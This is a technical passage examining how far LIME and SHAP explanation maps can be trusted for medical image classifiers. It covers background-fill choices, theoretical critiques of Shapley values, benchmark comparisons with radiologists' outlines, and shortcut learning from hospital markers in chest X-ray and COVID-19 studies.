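The choice of background data matters just as much when it is clear how the classifier works. For example, a classifier's score might be 0.6 times the average brightness of the lung plus 0.4 times that of the heart, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In one patient, an opacity has raised the lung's brightness to 0.7, while the heart's is 0.8, as in everyone else. For a linear model like this, a region's Shapley value, like its LIME coefficient, is its weight multiplied by the difference between its brightness and that of the fill, which here is the background average.

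| What replaces a hidden region | Credit for the lung | Credit for the heart | Score when everything is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Average of healthy films (lung 0.2, heart 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Average of pneumonia films (lung 0.7, heart 0.8) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The patient's score is 0.74 and the arithmetic is correct in every row. With the black fill, SHAP assigns a normal heart almost as much credit as the diseased lung, because hearts are bright on X-rays.

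Filling a region with black can even reverse the sign of its credit. The air around a collapsed lung looks dark, so a collapsed-lung detector might give the score $0.9-0.8x$ for a region of brightness $x$. Air with brightness 0.05 gives a score of 0.86. Filling the region with black raises the score to 0.90, so the air gets a credit of −0.04 and the map shows it as evidence against a collapsed lung. Filling the region with healthy lung of brightness 0.30 instead lowers the score to 0.66, so the same air gets a credit of +0.20.

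Changing the background therefore changes what a SHAP map explains. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a reading of SHAP, taken from earlier work, in which it explains why the model gave this output rather than the output for a reference case. For a clinician, the reference is usually a set of healthy films taken in the same position, while a developer looking for shortcuts needs films from several hospitals. If all the background films carry the same marker in the same corner, marginal replacement swaps the marker for an identical one and gives it no credit, however heavily the network relies on it. This can happen by accident, or a supplier could arrange it. Without a description of the background data, readers can't tell what a published SHAP map compares the image with.

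### Redundant and combined evidence

Kumar and colleagues see the choice between marginal and conditional replacement as a catch-22. Marginal replacement relies on out-of-distribution films. Conditional replacement avoids them, but it requires modeling how the regions depend on each other, and the credits then change with the number of features that carry the same information.

The three-region film illustrates the second problem. Suppose its scores are conditional averages, and the hospital's name, printed in another corner, appears exactly when the marker does. Counting the name as an additional region doesn't change the classifier, but the marker's credit drops from 0.60 to 0.28, the name also gets 0.28, and the opacity's credit rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The marker originally had three times the opacity's credit, but now the marker, name and opacity have roughly equal credit.

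Their other complaint is about features that affect the output only in combination, and it applies even when the features are independent. In their example, a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero. SHAP gives each feature an equal share of the output regardless of its value, so in a two-feature model with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. They attribute this to the additivity axiom, which they say suits additive models but has little justification for others. A clinician who ranks findings by the strength of their colour may see differences or similarities that come from this axiom.

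The best defense of SHAP is an earlier experiment by Lundberg and Lee. They described to 30 people a sickness score that gives 5 points for fever or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither. When asked to divide the 2 points of a patient with both symptoms, people tended to agree more with SHAP, which gives each symptom 1 point, than with the other methods. In a similar task, a second group of 52 people divided prize money among three men, mostly as SHAP would. Participants in both tasks knew exactly how the score worked, so their agreement is better evidence than the usual approval of a map that looks good.

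But the sickness score also shows how SHAP can mislead. Each symptom gets a credit of +1, although this patient's score would rise from 2 to 5 if either symptom went away. So removing a region with positive credit on a SHAP map may *increase* the disease score. People who see only the map, without knowing the rule, can't tell when this is the case. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which data scientists trusted SHAP's output too much and often misunderstood what it represented, and another study that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether predictions were correct.

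### Credit for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, test Shapley values against a definition from logic. They look for the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. Their example is a decision tree with four yes/no features and an input on which all four are 0. The output is 0, and features 2, 3 and 4 are enough to guarantee it. Feature 1 is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 0.17, larger in size than the −0.12 that each of the others gets. This happens because Shapley values also count a feature's effect while other features are still unknown. Before any feature is known, learning that feature 1 is 0 doubles the tree's average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

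They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For at least one of the 16 possible inputs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 61.7% of the functions and ranked first in 1.9%. Counted by input, their figures come to about 10% and 0.2%, so these misrankings do occur, but in a much smaller share of inputs than of functions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a later, more extreme example in which the one feature that determines the prediction gets a score of 0 and an irrelevant one gets −0.5.

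These results concern exact Shapley values for tiny models and assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely. For an X-ray, that would mean averaging over random static. The results prove that the definition permits such cases, but not how often they occur on X-rays with realistic background data. Marques-Silva and Huang also report little or no correlation in their experiments between exact Shapley values and the SHAP software's output, a separate concern that may matter more in practice.

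A defender can reply that the two approaches measure different things. Suppose a hospital flags every three-region film that scores above 0.5. The marker alone guarantees the flag, so the opacity is logically irrelevant to the decision. But the opacity also raises the score from 0.60 to 0.90, and SHAP assigns it 0.20 for that. The opacity therefore affects the score but not the decision, so a clinician who acts on the flag cannot infer from the opacity's SHAP credit that the decision depended on it.

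Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate this reply and reject it. They argue that a feature that plays no part in keeping or changing a prediction should get no importance, and they prove that the smallest sets of changes that flip a prediction never include an irrelevant feature. The critics' later work makes a narrower criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the choice of $v$ rather than to Shapley's formula, and Létoffé and colleagues describe corrected scores that keep the formula but replace the average in $v$ with a function based on the logical definition. This comes close to conceding the defender's point that the formula divides up whatever $v$ measures, and that the disagreement is about what $v$ should measure.

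### What a credit cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) contains the broadest of the theoretical results. It covers every method that meets two conditions, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The credits must add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the baseline, and when the model is a sum of single-feature models, each feature's credit must depend only on that feature's own model. The theorem concerns whether a user can tell from a feature's credit how the model responds to changes in that feature near the patient's image, for instance whether the score is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

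Two assumptions go into it. The background data must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, as a black image normally does. And the family of possible models must be rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, which holds for ordinary neural networks. Under these conditions, any rule for reading the credits satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

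The rule's sensitivity is the minimum probability that it flags a network that responds to the watermark, and its specificity is the minimum probability that it clears a network that doesn't. A rule with 80% sensitivity can have at most 20% specificity, which is no better than flagging networks at random with 80% probability.

The proof works because the credit depends on how the network's score changes from the baseline to the image, and the score can vary in almost any way in between. For example, a marker might have a brightness of 0.9 and a black baseline. If a network's score climbs steeply between 0.3 and 0.5 and is flat around 0.9, the marker gets a large credit although small changes to it have no effect. If another network's score rises and then falls back to its starting level just as the brightness reaches 0.9, the marker gets no credit, even though the slightest change to it moves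 the score. A blank corner on a SHAP map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the marker.

SHAP's credit for the first network correctly reflects the effect of hiding regions, since blacking out the marker does lower the score. The theorem also concerns guarantees over all possible networks, and SHAP may be more reliable on those that real training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory leaves this open, and tested it on three standard collections of small images (digits, clothing and everyday objects), with ten trained networks for each. They changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the credits predicted the effect on the output. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and LIME all did little better than guessing. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments tested only single pixels, which are much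 smaller than a superpixel or a hospital marker. The experiments therefore provide rather little evidence about the maps that a radiologist would see.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a negative result for much simpler functions, with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about the model, then querying it directly. They calculate that, for a ten-pixel watermark and a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations would have a more than 90% chance of detecting a dependence above 1%, with no false alarms. A developer who suspects that a model relies on the corner marker can run a rougher version of this test by painting the marker out, or pasting it in, on a few hundred films and checking how the scores change.

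## How well the maps match radiologists' annotations and each other

Researchers can check an explanation map by comparing it with a radiologist's outline of the disease or with the map that a second method produces for the same image. Neither check requires knowledge of how the network works. Published results for LIME and SHAP range from very little agreement to fairly good overlap, and part of that range may come from the researchers' choice of images and cut-offs.

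### Three methods on one mammogram classifier

Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan (2022) ran an early direct test in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*. They trained an eight-layer network to classify breast masses in mammograms as benign or malignant, using 2,124 images for training, 56 for validation and 56 for testing. The network classified 54 of the test images correctly (96.4%) but only 49 of the validation images (87.5%), so the test figure probably overstates its accuracy.

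They explained all 56 test images with LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations). Like the other two, RISE hides random parts of the image, but it doesn't use superpixels. It gives a pixel a high score if the network's output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

Rafferty and colleagues' LIME maps mark the six most important regions without ranking the pixels inside them. So the researchers counted the pixels in those regions, took the same number of highest-ranked pixels from each of the other two maps, and measured how much the sets overlapped.

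| Maps compared | Average share of top pixels in common | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and RISE | 28.3% | 7.7% | 52.2% |
| LIME and SHAP | 24.7% | 8.7% | 48.2% |
| RISE and SHAP | 22.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| All three | 9.5% | 0.0% | 25.9% |

The choice of six regions, if anything, favored the methods. Rafferty and colleagues tried three to seven regions on 30 validation images and chose six because agreement among all three methods first fell at seven.

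The table doesn't include a chance baseline. If two maps each mark a share $q$ of the image at random, they have on average a share $q$ of their marked pixels in common, and three such maps have $q^2$. The paper doesn't report how much of each mammogram the six regions covered. An overlap of 25% would be five times the chance level if they covered 5% of the image, but equal to chance if they covered 25%. The three-way overlap of 9.5% may reflect some real agreement, since three random maps that shared a quarter of their pixels in pairs would all agree on only about 6%. However, part of that gap could arise because the regions covered more of some images than of others.

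Rafferty and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to compare how the methods rank the pixels. Tau is the share of pixel pairs that two maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated rankings. Over the whole image, tau was 0.15 for LIME and SHAP and below 0.005 for the other two pairs of methods. Rafferty and colleagues think the most likely reason LIME and SHAP had the closest rankings is that both give one score to a whole region.

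Two radiologists then scored the maps for ten of the images, five benign and five malignant, from 0 (completely different from the radiologist's opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). Neither radiologist gave any map a 3, and half of the 60 scores were 0. The averages below come from the individual scores in the paper's appendix.

| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist | Scores of 0 (out of 20) |
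|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.4 | 13 |
| SHAP | 0.6 | 0.7 | 9 |
| RISE | 1.1 | 0.4 | 8 |

The paper concludes that RISE performed best, probably because it works without superpixels and is less likely to miss a small tumour, but that ranking depends on the first radiologist's scores. The second radiologist preferred SHAP and gave RISE and LIME the same average. The two gave identical scores to only 17 of the 30 maps, and with only ten images, the order of the methods could easily change. The low scores are harder to dismiss than the ranking. LIME's maps of the five malignant mammograms received a total of one point out of a possible 30.

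The radiologists complained that the maps highlighted fragments of the tumour along with many irrelevant areas, and that they did not reflect the shape, margins and density of the mass. The last complaint is partly about the format, since a map of locations can highlight an irregular margin but can't show whether the network relied on its irregularity.

Rafferty and colleagues assume that the explanation methods are at fault and not the network, because the network was so accurate. This assumption is weak, and they list it among the study's limitations. All three methods did badly on the same images, where they highlighted the background around irregularly shaped breasts, as one would expect if the network responded to the background there. But all three methods also hide parts of the image, so the unrealistic inputs this creates could also explain the shared errors.

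### Higher scores on brain scans

Brain-tumour studies report much better results. Abraham, Palanisamy and Veerapu (2025), in *Transparent brain tumor detection using DenseNet169 and LIME*, trained a network to sort MRI scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". They measured the intersection over union (IoU) between each method's highlighted area and radiologists' outlines of the tumour on 100 scans. Grad-CAM averaged 0.68, Integrated Gradients 0.63, LIME 0.61 and Deep SHAP 0.60. The standard deviations across scans were 0.10 to 0.14, so the gaps between LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are small by comparison.

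If the highlight and the tumour are the same size, an IoU of 0.61 means they share about 76% of their area. On the same assumption, the 24.7% that LIME and SHAP had in common on mammograms is an IoU of about 0.14.

Abraham and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 100 scans or what cut-off turned each map into a highlighted area. An invented example shows how much the cut-off can matter. A tumour covers 1,000 pixels. LIME's top region has 900 pixels, 700 of them inside the tumour. The second has 600 pixels, with 200 inside, and the next three have 600 each and miss the tumour. The IoU is 0.58 with one region highlighted, 0.56 with two and 0.26 with five, though the explanation is the same each time. A researcher could also use the tumour's outline to pick the best cut-off for each scan, which would raise the average IoU without improving any map.

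The size and position of the tumours also affect the IoU. A random highlight covering 10% of an image would have an IoU of about 0.02 with a lesion that covers 2%, while a highlight and a tumour that each cover 30% would score about 0.18 by chance. Pituitary tumours occur in roughly the same place in everyone, so on scans taken from the same angle, a fixed patch drawn over the pituitary gland would overlap with many of them even though it ignores the network. Reporting the score of such a patch would show how much of the 0.61 the network's behaviour accounts for.

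Some favourable reports contain no measurements. Saranya and Suganya (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Post Hoc Interpretability Methods for Clinical Trust*, trained five networks, four of them pretrained, to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour, and applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to the networks. They compared the pretrained networks on one scan and judged the maps by eye, with no tumour outlines or overlap scores. They conclude that the agreement among the three methods confirms that the networks relied mainly on the tumour.

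One of the five, EfficientNetB0, classified only 61.7% of the test images correctly, yet its maps reportedly also lie on the tumour. This is possible because a network can respond to a tumour and still get its type wrong. A doctor who saw a map centred on the tumour would therefore have had no warning that it came from the weakest network in the study. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that a plausible heat map can accompany an incorrect prediction.

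Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than Saranya and Suganya suggest, because the same fill can distort both LIME and the versions of SHAP that hide regions. Disagreement doesn't prove that either map is wrong, because the methods measure different things. On the three-region film, for example, LIME's credit for the opacity matched SHAP's under only one of the three weightings.

### Earlier tests on chest X-rays

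Larger studies had already tested gradient-based maps against radiologists' annotations. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight methods on two collections of chest X-rays, one annotated for collapsed lungs and the other for pneumonia. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to avoid choosing a cut-off. For every cut-off, this curve plots the share of highlighted pixels inside the annotation against the share of the annotation that the map highlights.

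For collapsed lungs, the best of the eight methods reached 0.224, while a U-Net, a network trained on the outlines, reached 0.404. For pneumonia, the best method reached 0.519, and a network trained to draw boxes around the disease reached 0.596. A network trained to locate the disease is therefore the better choice for finding it. The comparison is a less fair test of the explanations, because a classifier may need only a short stretch of the lung's edge to recognise a collapsed lung, and a faithful map would then miss most of the outline.

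*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared the overlap scores of seven methods with those of a separate group of radiologists. Radiologists don't outline a disease identically, so no map can be expected to reach an IoU of 1. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's maps tended to be better when the network's confidence was higher.

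Neither study included LIME or SHAP. Small findings are probably a problem for LIME too, since a nodule may be smaller than one superpixel, but these results don't show how large the problem is.

### What overlap leaves open

IoU depends only on the map and the expert's outline, not on the classifier. A supplier could sell a pneumonia classifier that responds only to the hospital's corner marker, and produce its "explanations" with a separate network trained to outline lung opacities. The maps would overlap well with the radiologists' outlines but be entirely unfaithful to the classifier. Conversely, in the three-region film, a map of the top region, the marker, has an IoU of 0 with the opacity, although it correctly identifies what the classifier depends on most.

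Overlap with radiologists' annotations measures a map's plausibility, and even a high score cannot establish that the map is faithful to the classifier. Overlap can still provide some evidence, because LIME and SHAP compute their maps from changes in the classifier's output, without using the radiologist's outline. If the disease appears in a different place on each film and the maps highlight it far more often than chance or a fixed patch would, the most likely explanation is that hiding the diseased area changes the output. Even then, the classifier may be responding to something next to the disease, such as a chest tube, or relying on other areas as well.

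There is also a duller possibility. Disease is often bright, sharp-edged or otherwise conspicuous, and a method that highlights conspicuous things will find it whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to detect this:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer from the output backwards.
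3. Compute the map again for the same image.
4. Compare the two maps, for example with the structural similarity index (SSIM).

Randomising the weights destroys everything the network learned. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have depended much on that learning and may show little more than the image's edges. In a variant of the test, the researchers retrain the network on shuffled labels and check whether the map changes. Several popular methods produced similar-looking maps after such changes to the network. Arun and colleagues found that five of the eight methods failed the randomisation test on the collapsed-lung films and two failed it on the pneumonia films.

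Passing the test proves little, because a method that returned fresh random noise each time would also pass. The comparison in step 4 can mislead too, because SSIM is 1 wherever both maps are blank. If the highlights cover only a tenth of the image, the average SSIM can stay near 0.8 or higher even when they have moved to a completely different place. LIME takes its superpixel boundaries from the image, not the network, so a LIME map of a randomised network still follows the outlines of the anatomy and can look meaningful. For LIME, comparing the regions' coefficients makes more sense than comparing the finished maps.

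### Scores based on the classifier's output

Expert outlines can't show whether a map reflects what the classifier uses, so recent benchmarks mostly use versions of the erasure test. A deletion score is the classifier's average confidence as the program removes pixels from most to least important, so a lower score is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. Both tests measure the classifier's response, but their results depend heavily on how the test is set up.

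One such detail is the fill that replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared attribution methods using nine fills on two networks trained on everyday photographs. The methods' ranking by deletion changed so much with the fill that the study calls deletion too dependent on it to be reliable. Insertion was steadier, though less so on the second network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found similar instability on breast MRI. Most of the methods that explain a particular class located the lesion in malignant cases, so they looked similarly good by eye. But their faithfulness scores differed substantially, and their ranking depended on the fill, on whether the test used deletion or insertion, and on whether it removed all the pixels or only the first part.

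Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues presented a broader study at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* tested 11 methods on everyday photographs and on ten sets from MedMNIST, a standardised collection of small medical images. The three networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional; ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how they relate; and CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with text. The 11 methods do not include LIME or SHAP. The most similar one is occlusion, which slides a small mask across the image and records how much the network's confidence drops.

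No method ranked first across all networks and tests. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image, ranked first overall on ResNet-50 but eleventh on ViT-Base. Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base and fourth on ResNet-50, and occlusion ranked first on CLIP. The choice of test mattered as much as the network. With ResNet-50 on the photographs, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods (0.630) and the worst deletion score (0.165), although both tests are supposed to measure faithfulness.

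For the benchmark's "localization" axis, Kowsar and colleagues restore the top-ranked regions of a blurred image and measure how far the classifier's output recovers. They measure this once by the classifier's confidence and once by whether it picks the right class. Neither measure compares the maps with expert outlines, which the benchmark's MedMNIST data lack. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) inspected the MedMNIST files and found class labels but no masks or boxes.

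Some of the benchmark's medical results call for caution. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* lists identical averages for the two localization measures in every ResNet-50 table, so the second measure adds no information to the overall ranking. It also reports that ResNet-50 assigned effectively every test image to a single class on two of the medical sets. On the breast ultrasound set, deletion scores for ten of the 11 methods were above 0.7, which means the network's confidence stayed high even as most of the image was removed. The score then depends heavily on how the network classifies a nearly blank image.

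The six measures also leave out the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, ranked first for skin images on both ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. But Kowsar and colleagues cite the earlier finding that its maps can be unrelated to what the network has learned.

The benchmark excludes both of MedMNIST's chest X-ray sets, one because of its severe class imbalance and the other because its results were unstable. In *Hallucinating Health*, Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) used chest X-rays to study how scarce training data affects explanations. They trained ResNet-50 on between 50 and 1,000 images to detect pneumonia in children, then ran deletion tests. In their scoring, a positive number means removing the highlighted pixels lowered the network's confidence.

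| Training images | Network's confidence | Grad-CAM | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9922 | 0.0064 | −0.0029 |
| 100 | 0.9976 | 0.0269 | −0.0021 |
| 200 | 0.9991 | 0.0028 | −0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | −0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 0.9999 | 0.0003 | −0.0001 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that faithfulness degrades critically when data are scarce. The table doesn't support this, since Grad-CAM scored higher with 50 or 100 images than with 1,000, and every score is close to zero. The scores are probably this low because the model's confidence is saturated, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. A confidence of 0.9999 corresponds to log-odds of about 9.2. If removing a region halved the log-odds to 4.6, the confidence would fall to 0.990, a change of less than 0.01. A perfectly faithful map could therefore score almost zero. Measuring the drop in log-odds instead would avoid much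 of this problem.

LIME appears in the study only in a few side comparisons, two of them on single images. In one, the network's confidence began at about 0.24 and stayed between 0.20 and 0.28 as the program removed LIME's top regions, while removing Gradient SHAP's top pixels lowered it to 0.11. On what the paper calls a larger held-out sample, confidence stayed near 0.55 for LIME and Grad-CAM but fell to about 0.25 for Gradient SHAP once the program had removed 80–90% of the pixels. Gradient SHAP's larger drops may partly reflect the way it scores images. It scores individual pixels, so its top pixels can be scattered over the whole film, and removing them may damage the texture everywhere. That damage alone could lower the confidence. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pixels would show how much of the fall is unrelated to the explanation.

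## Attributions outside the relevant anatomy

The strongest colours in an explanation map sometimes fall in a corner of the film, along its border or on the empty background, as they did in LIME and SHAP maps for some of Rafferty and colleagues' mammograms. This may mean that the classifier has learned the wrong thing. But the classifier may instead ignore the region, in which case the explanation method has made an error, or the region may contain information that a doctor would use too.

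### Telling the causes apart

A model may rely on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's marker on a chest X-ray, or ink that a doctor drew around a mole or a coloured patch stuck beside it in a skin photograph. The explanation method can also cause errors through the way it hides regions. Filling hidden regions with black can make anything bright seem important, and running LIME with too few masks can make a region seem important when it has no effect. Legitimate context is harder to recognise. For example, an enlarged heart makes fluid in the lungs more likely, so a map for lung fluid that highlights the heart may reflect sound reasoning.

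| Cause of the highlight | Realistic edit of the region | Test at another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The score changes | Performance usually falls |
| Error by the explanation method | The score barely changes | No particular effect |
| Legitimate context | The score changes | Performance usually holds |

A realistic edit might replace a marker with blank film, or with the marker from another patient's film. A black square would be a poor choice because its unusual appearance alone could change the classifier's score. Editing reveals errors by the explanation method, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from legitimate context, since the classifier uses the region in both cases. Distinguishing them requires medical knowledge of why the region is connected with the disease, and evidence that the connection holds elsewhere.

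Researchers can also plant a shortcut by adding an artificial marker to the training images of one class. Once they have checked that the network relies on the marker, they know that a faithful attribution map should highlight it, and they can test whether an explanation method does so.

### Pneumonia classifiers that recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a real counterpart to the invented hospital marker in the earlier sections. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

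A network with CheXNet's design, trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai, reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading, because the same network scored just 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH X-rays alone. It scored higher on the combined set because pneumonia is far more common among Mount Sinai patients than NIH patients. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital gives an AUROC of 0.861.

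Knowing a patient's hospital gives some information about whether they have pneumonia, since a doctor would also expect more pneumonia where the patients are sicker. But it can't help decide which of two patients at the same hospital has the disease.

To test whether the networks used this difference, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how these cases were divided between the hospitals.

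| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well on the Indiana films as on films from the training hospitals. With unequal rates, its score at the training hospitals rose and was 0.10 to 0.26 higher than its score in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise and their order means little, but the difference between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant in all four unequal sets.

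Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. Its class activation maps highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The maps show that a network can identify the hospital from the token. People often cite them as evidence that a pneumonia detector read the token, which goes a little too far because the maps explain a different network. The experiment with unequal rates shows that pneumonia networks used information about which hospital a film came from, but not which clue they got it from.

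Zech and colleagues also divided each film into a grid of 49 squares and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. Painting out the token would therefore have left most of the shortcut in place.

### COVID-19 films from two sources

Many early COVID-19 classifiers had an even worse problem, because their developers took the COVID-19 films from one source and the other films from another. Any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took the negative films from ChestX-ray14, CheXNet's training collection, and the positive films from a collection of 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites.

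The network did well on held-out films from these sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a network on the Spanish films, where both classes came from the same region, and it did just as badly on the first collection. Simpler networks also performed worse on films from the collection they weren't trained on.

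Performance might have dropped simply because the Spanish films were harder to classify. Their labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal-looking X-ray. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, but the drop in performance remained.

DeGrave and colleagues computed their maps with Expected Gradients, the calculation behind Gradient SHAP, so the maps belong to the SHAP family, although they don't use that name. They used COVID-negative training films as background data. This suited a search for shortcuts, because the markers on the negative films differed in style from those on the positive films.

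The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the film, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one positive film, the map highlighted only the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues attributed highlights on the heart and diaphragm to differences in how patients were positioned, since radiologists don't routinely look there for COVID-19. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also found highlights on the margins of the heart, but counted them among the clinically relevant regions. The two teams attributed similar highlights to different causes, and it isn't possible to tell from the maps which team was right.

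### Moving markers and shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues then exchanged the left–right markers between one positive and one negative film. A pasted patch leaves a visible seam, which could change the score by itself, so they also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film receives the negative film's marker | −5.63 | 0 |
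| Negative film receives the positive film's marker | +13.85 | 4 |
| Negative film's shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 |

The last column is calculated from the p-values in the paper. A rise of 13.85 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a predicted probability from 0.01% to 99%. These results are for individual films, so they don't show the average size of the effect, but they do rule out the possibility that the explanation method was wrong about the marker on those films.

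The maps highlighted the shoulders and collarbones on positive films but not on negative ones. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that these sat at the very top of the positive films and slightly lower on the others, and guessed that the network was responding to shoulders in the upper corners. When they moved the shoulders on a negative patient's film to those corners, the score rose and the map began to highlight them.

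The paper justifies its choice of method by claiming that such methods are guaranteed to credit important pixels and never unimportant ones. The first half of that claim is too strong, because a network can depend on a marker that gets no credit, as in the earlier example of a score that rises and then falls back to its starting level. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the guarantee, because the edits provide independent evidence.

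Editing films by hand can test only features that someone has thought of. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and vice versa, requiring that a film converted and then converted back look like the original. The converted films had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different markers and different brightness along the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably put the converted films in their new class, so the changes included most of what the classifiers relied on. Because these features all changed at once, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered.

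### Shortcuts that work at other hospitals

Testing at a second hospital reveals a shortcut only if the pattern behind it is missing there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front or back, about as well on images from other hospitals as on images from the source they were trained on. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a classifier that relies on sex will keep some of its performance at the second. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both of the study's datasets. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, because half of it disappeared at the new hospitals and shared shortcuts could explain part of the rest.

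Medical practice can create a shortcut that works at almost every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tube, a treatment for collapsed lung that may have been the clue in CheXNet's example of that condition. A network that detects the tube will do well at any hospital that treats the condition in the usual way. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without a tube, it could miss the cases it is meant to find. Testing it separately on untreated patients would expose the problem, while adding more hospitals might not.

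### Keeping only the lungs

One remedy is to mask everything except the lungs before the film is given to the classifier. This removes corner markers and borders, so no map can highlight them. Any difference in brightness, contrast or image compression that extends across the lungs remains, and the outline of the mask still shows how the patient was standing.

*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux in which one network outlines the lungs and a second classifies what is inside them as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. The explanation maps agreed with the areas that radiologists had marked as potentially important, but Bassi and Attux found signs of bias from the choice of datasets.

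The opposite experiment, in which a developer blacks out the lungs and trains a new classifier on the rest of the film, is often more informative. If the new classifier still detects pneumonia well, the surroundings predict the label in that dataset, and a high test score for the original classifier is weak evidence that it uses the lungs. Because this experiment shows only what information the data contain, the developer still has to edit the original classifier's input to find out what that classifier uses.

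### Planting a marker in the corner

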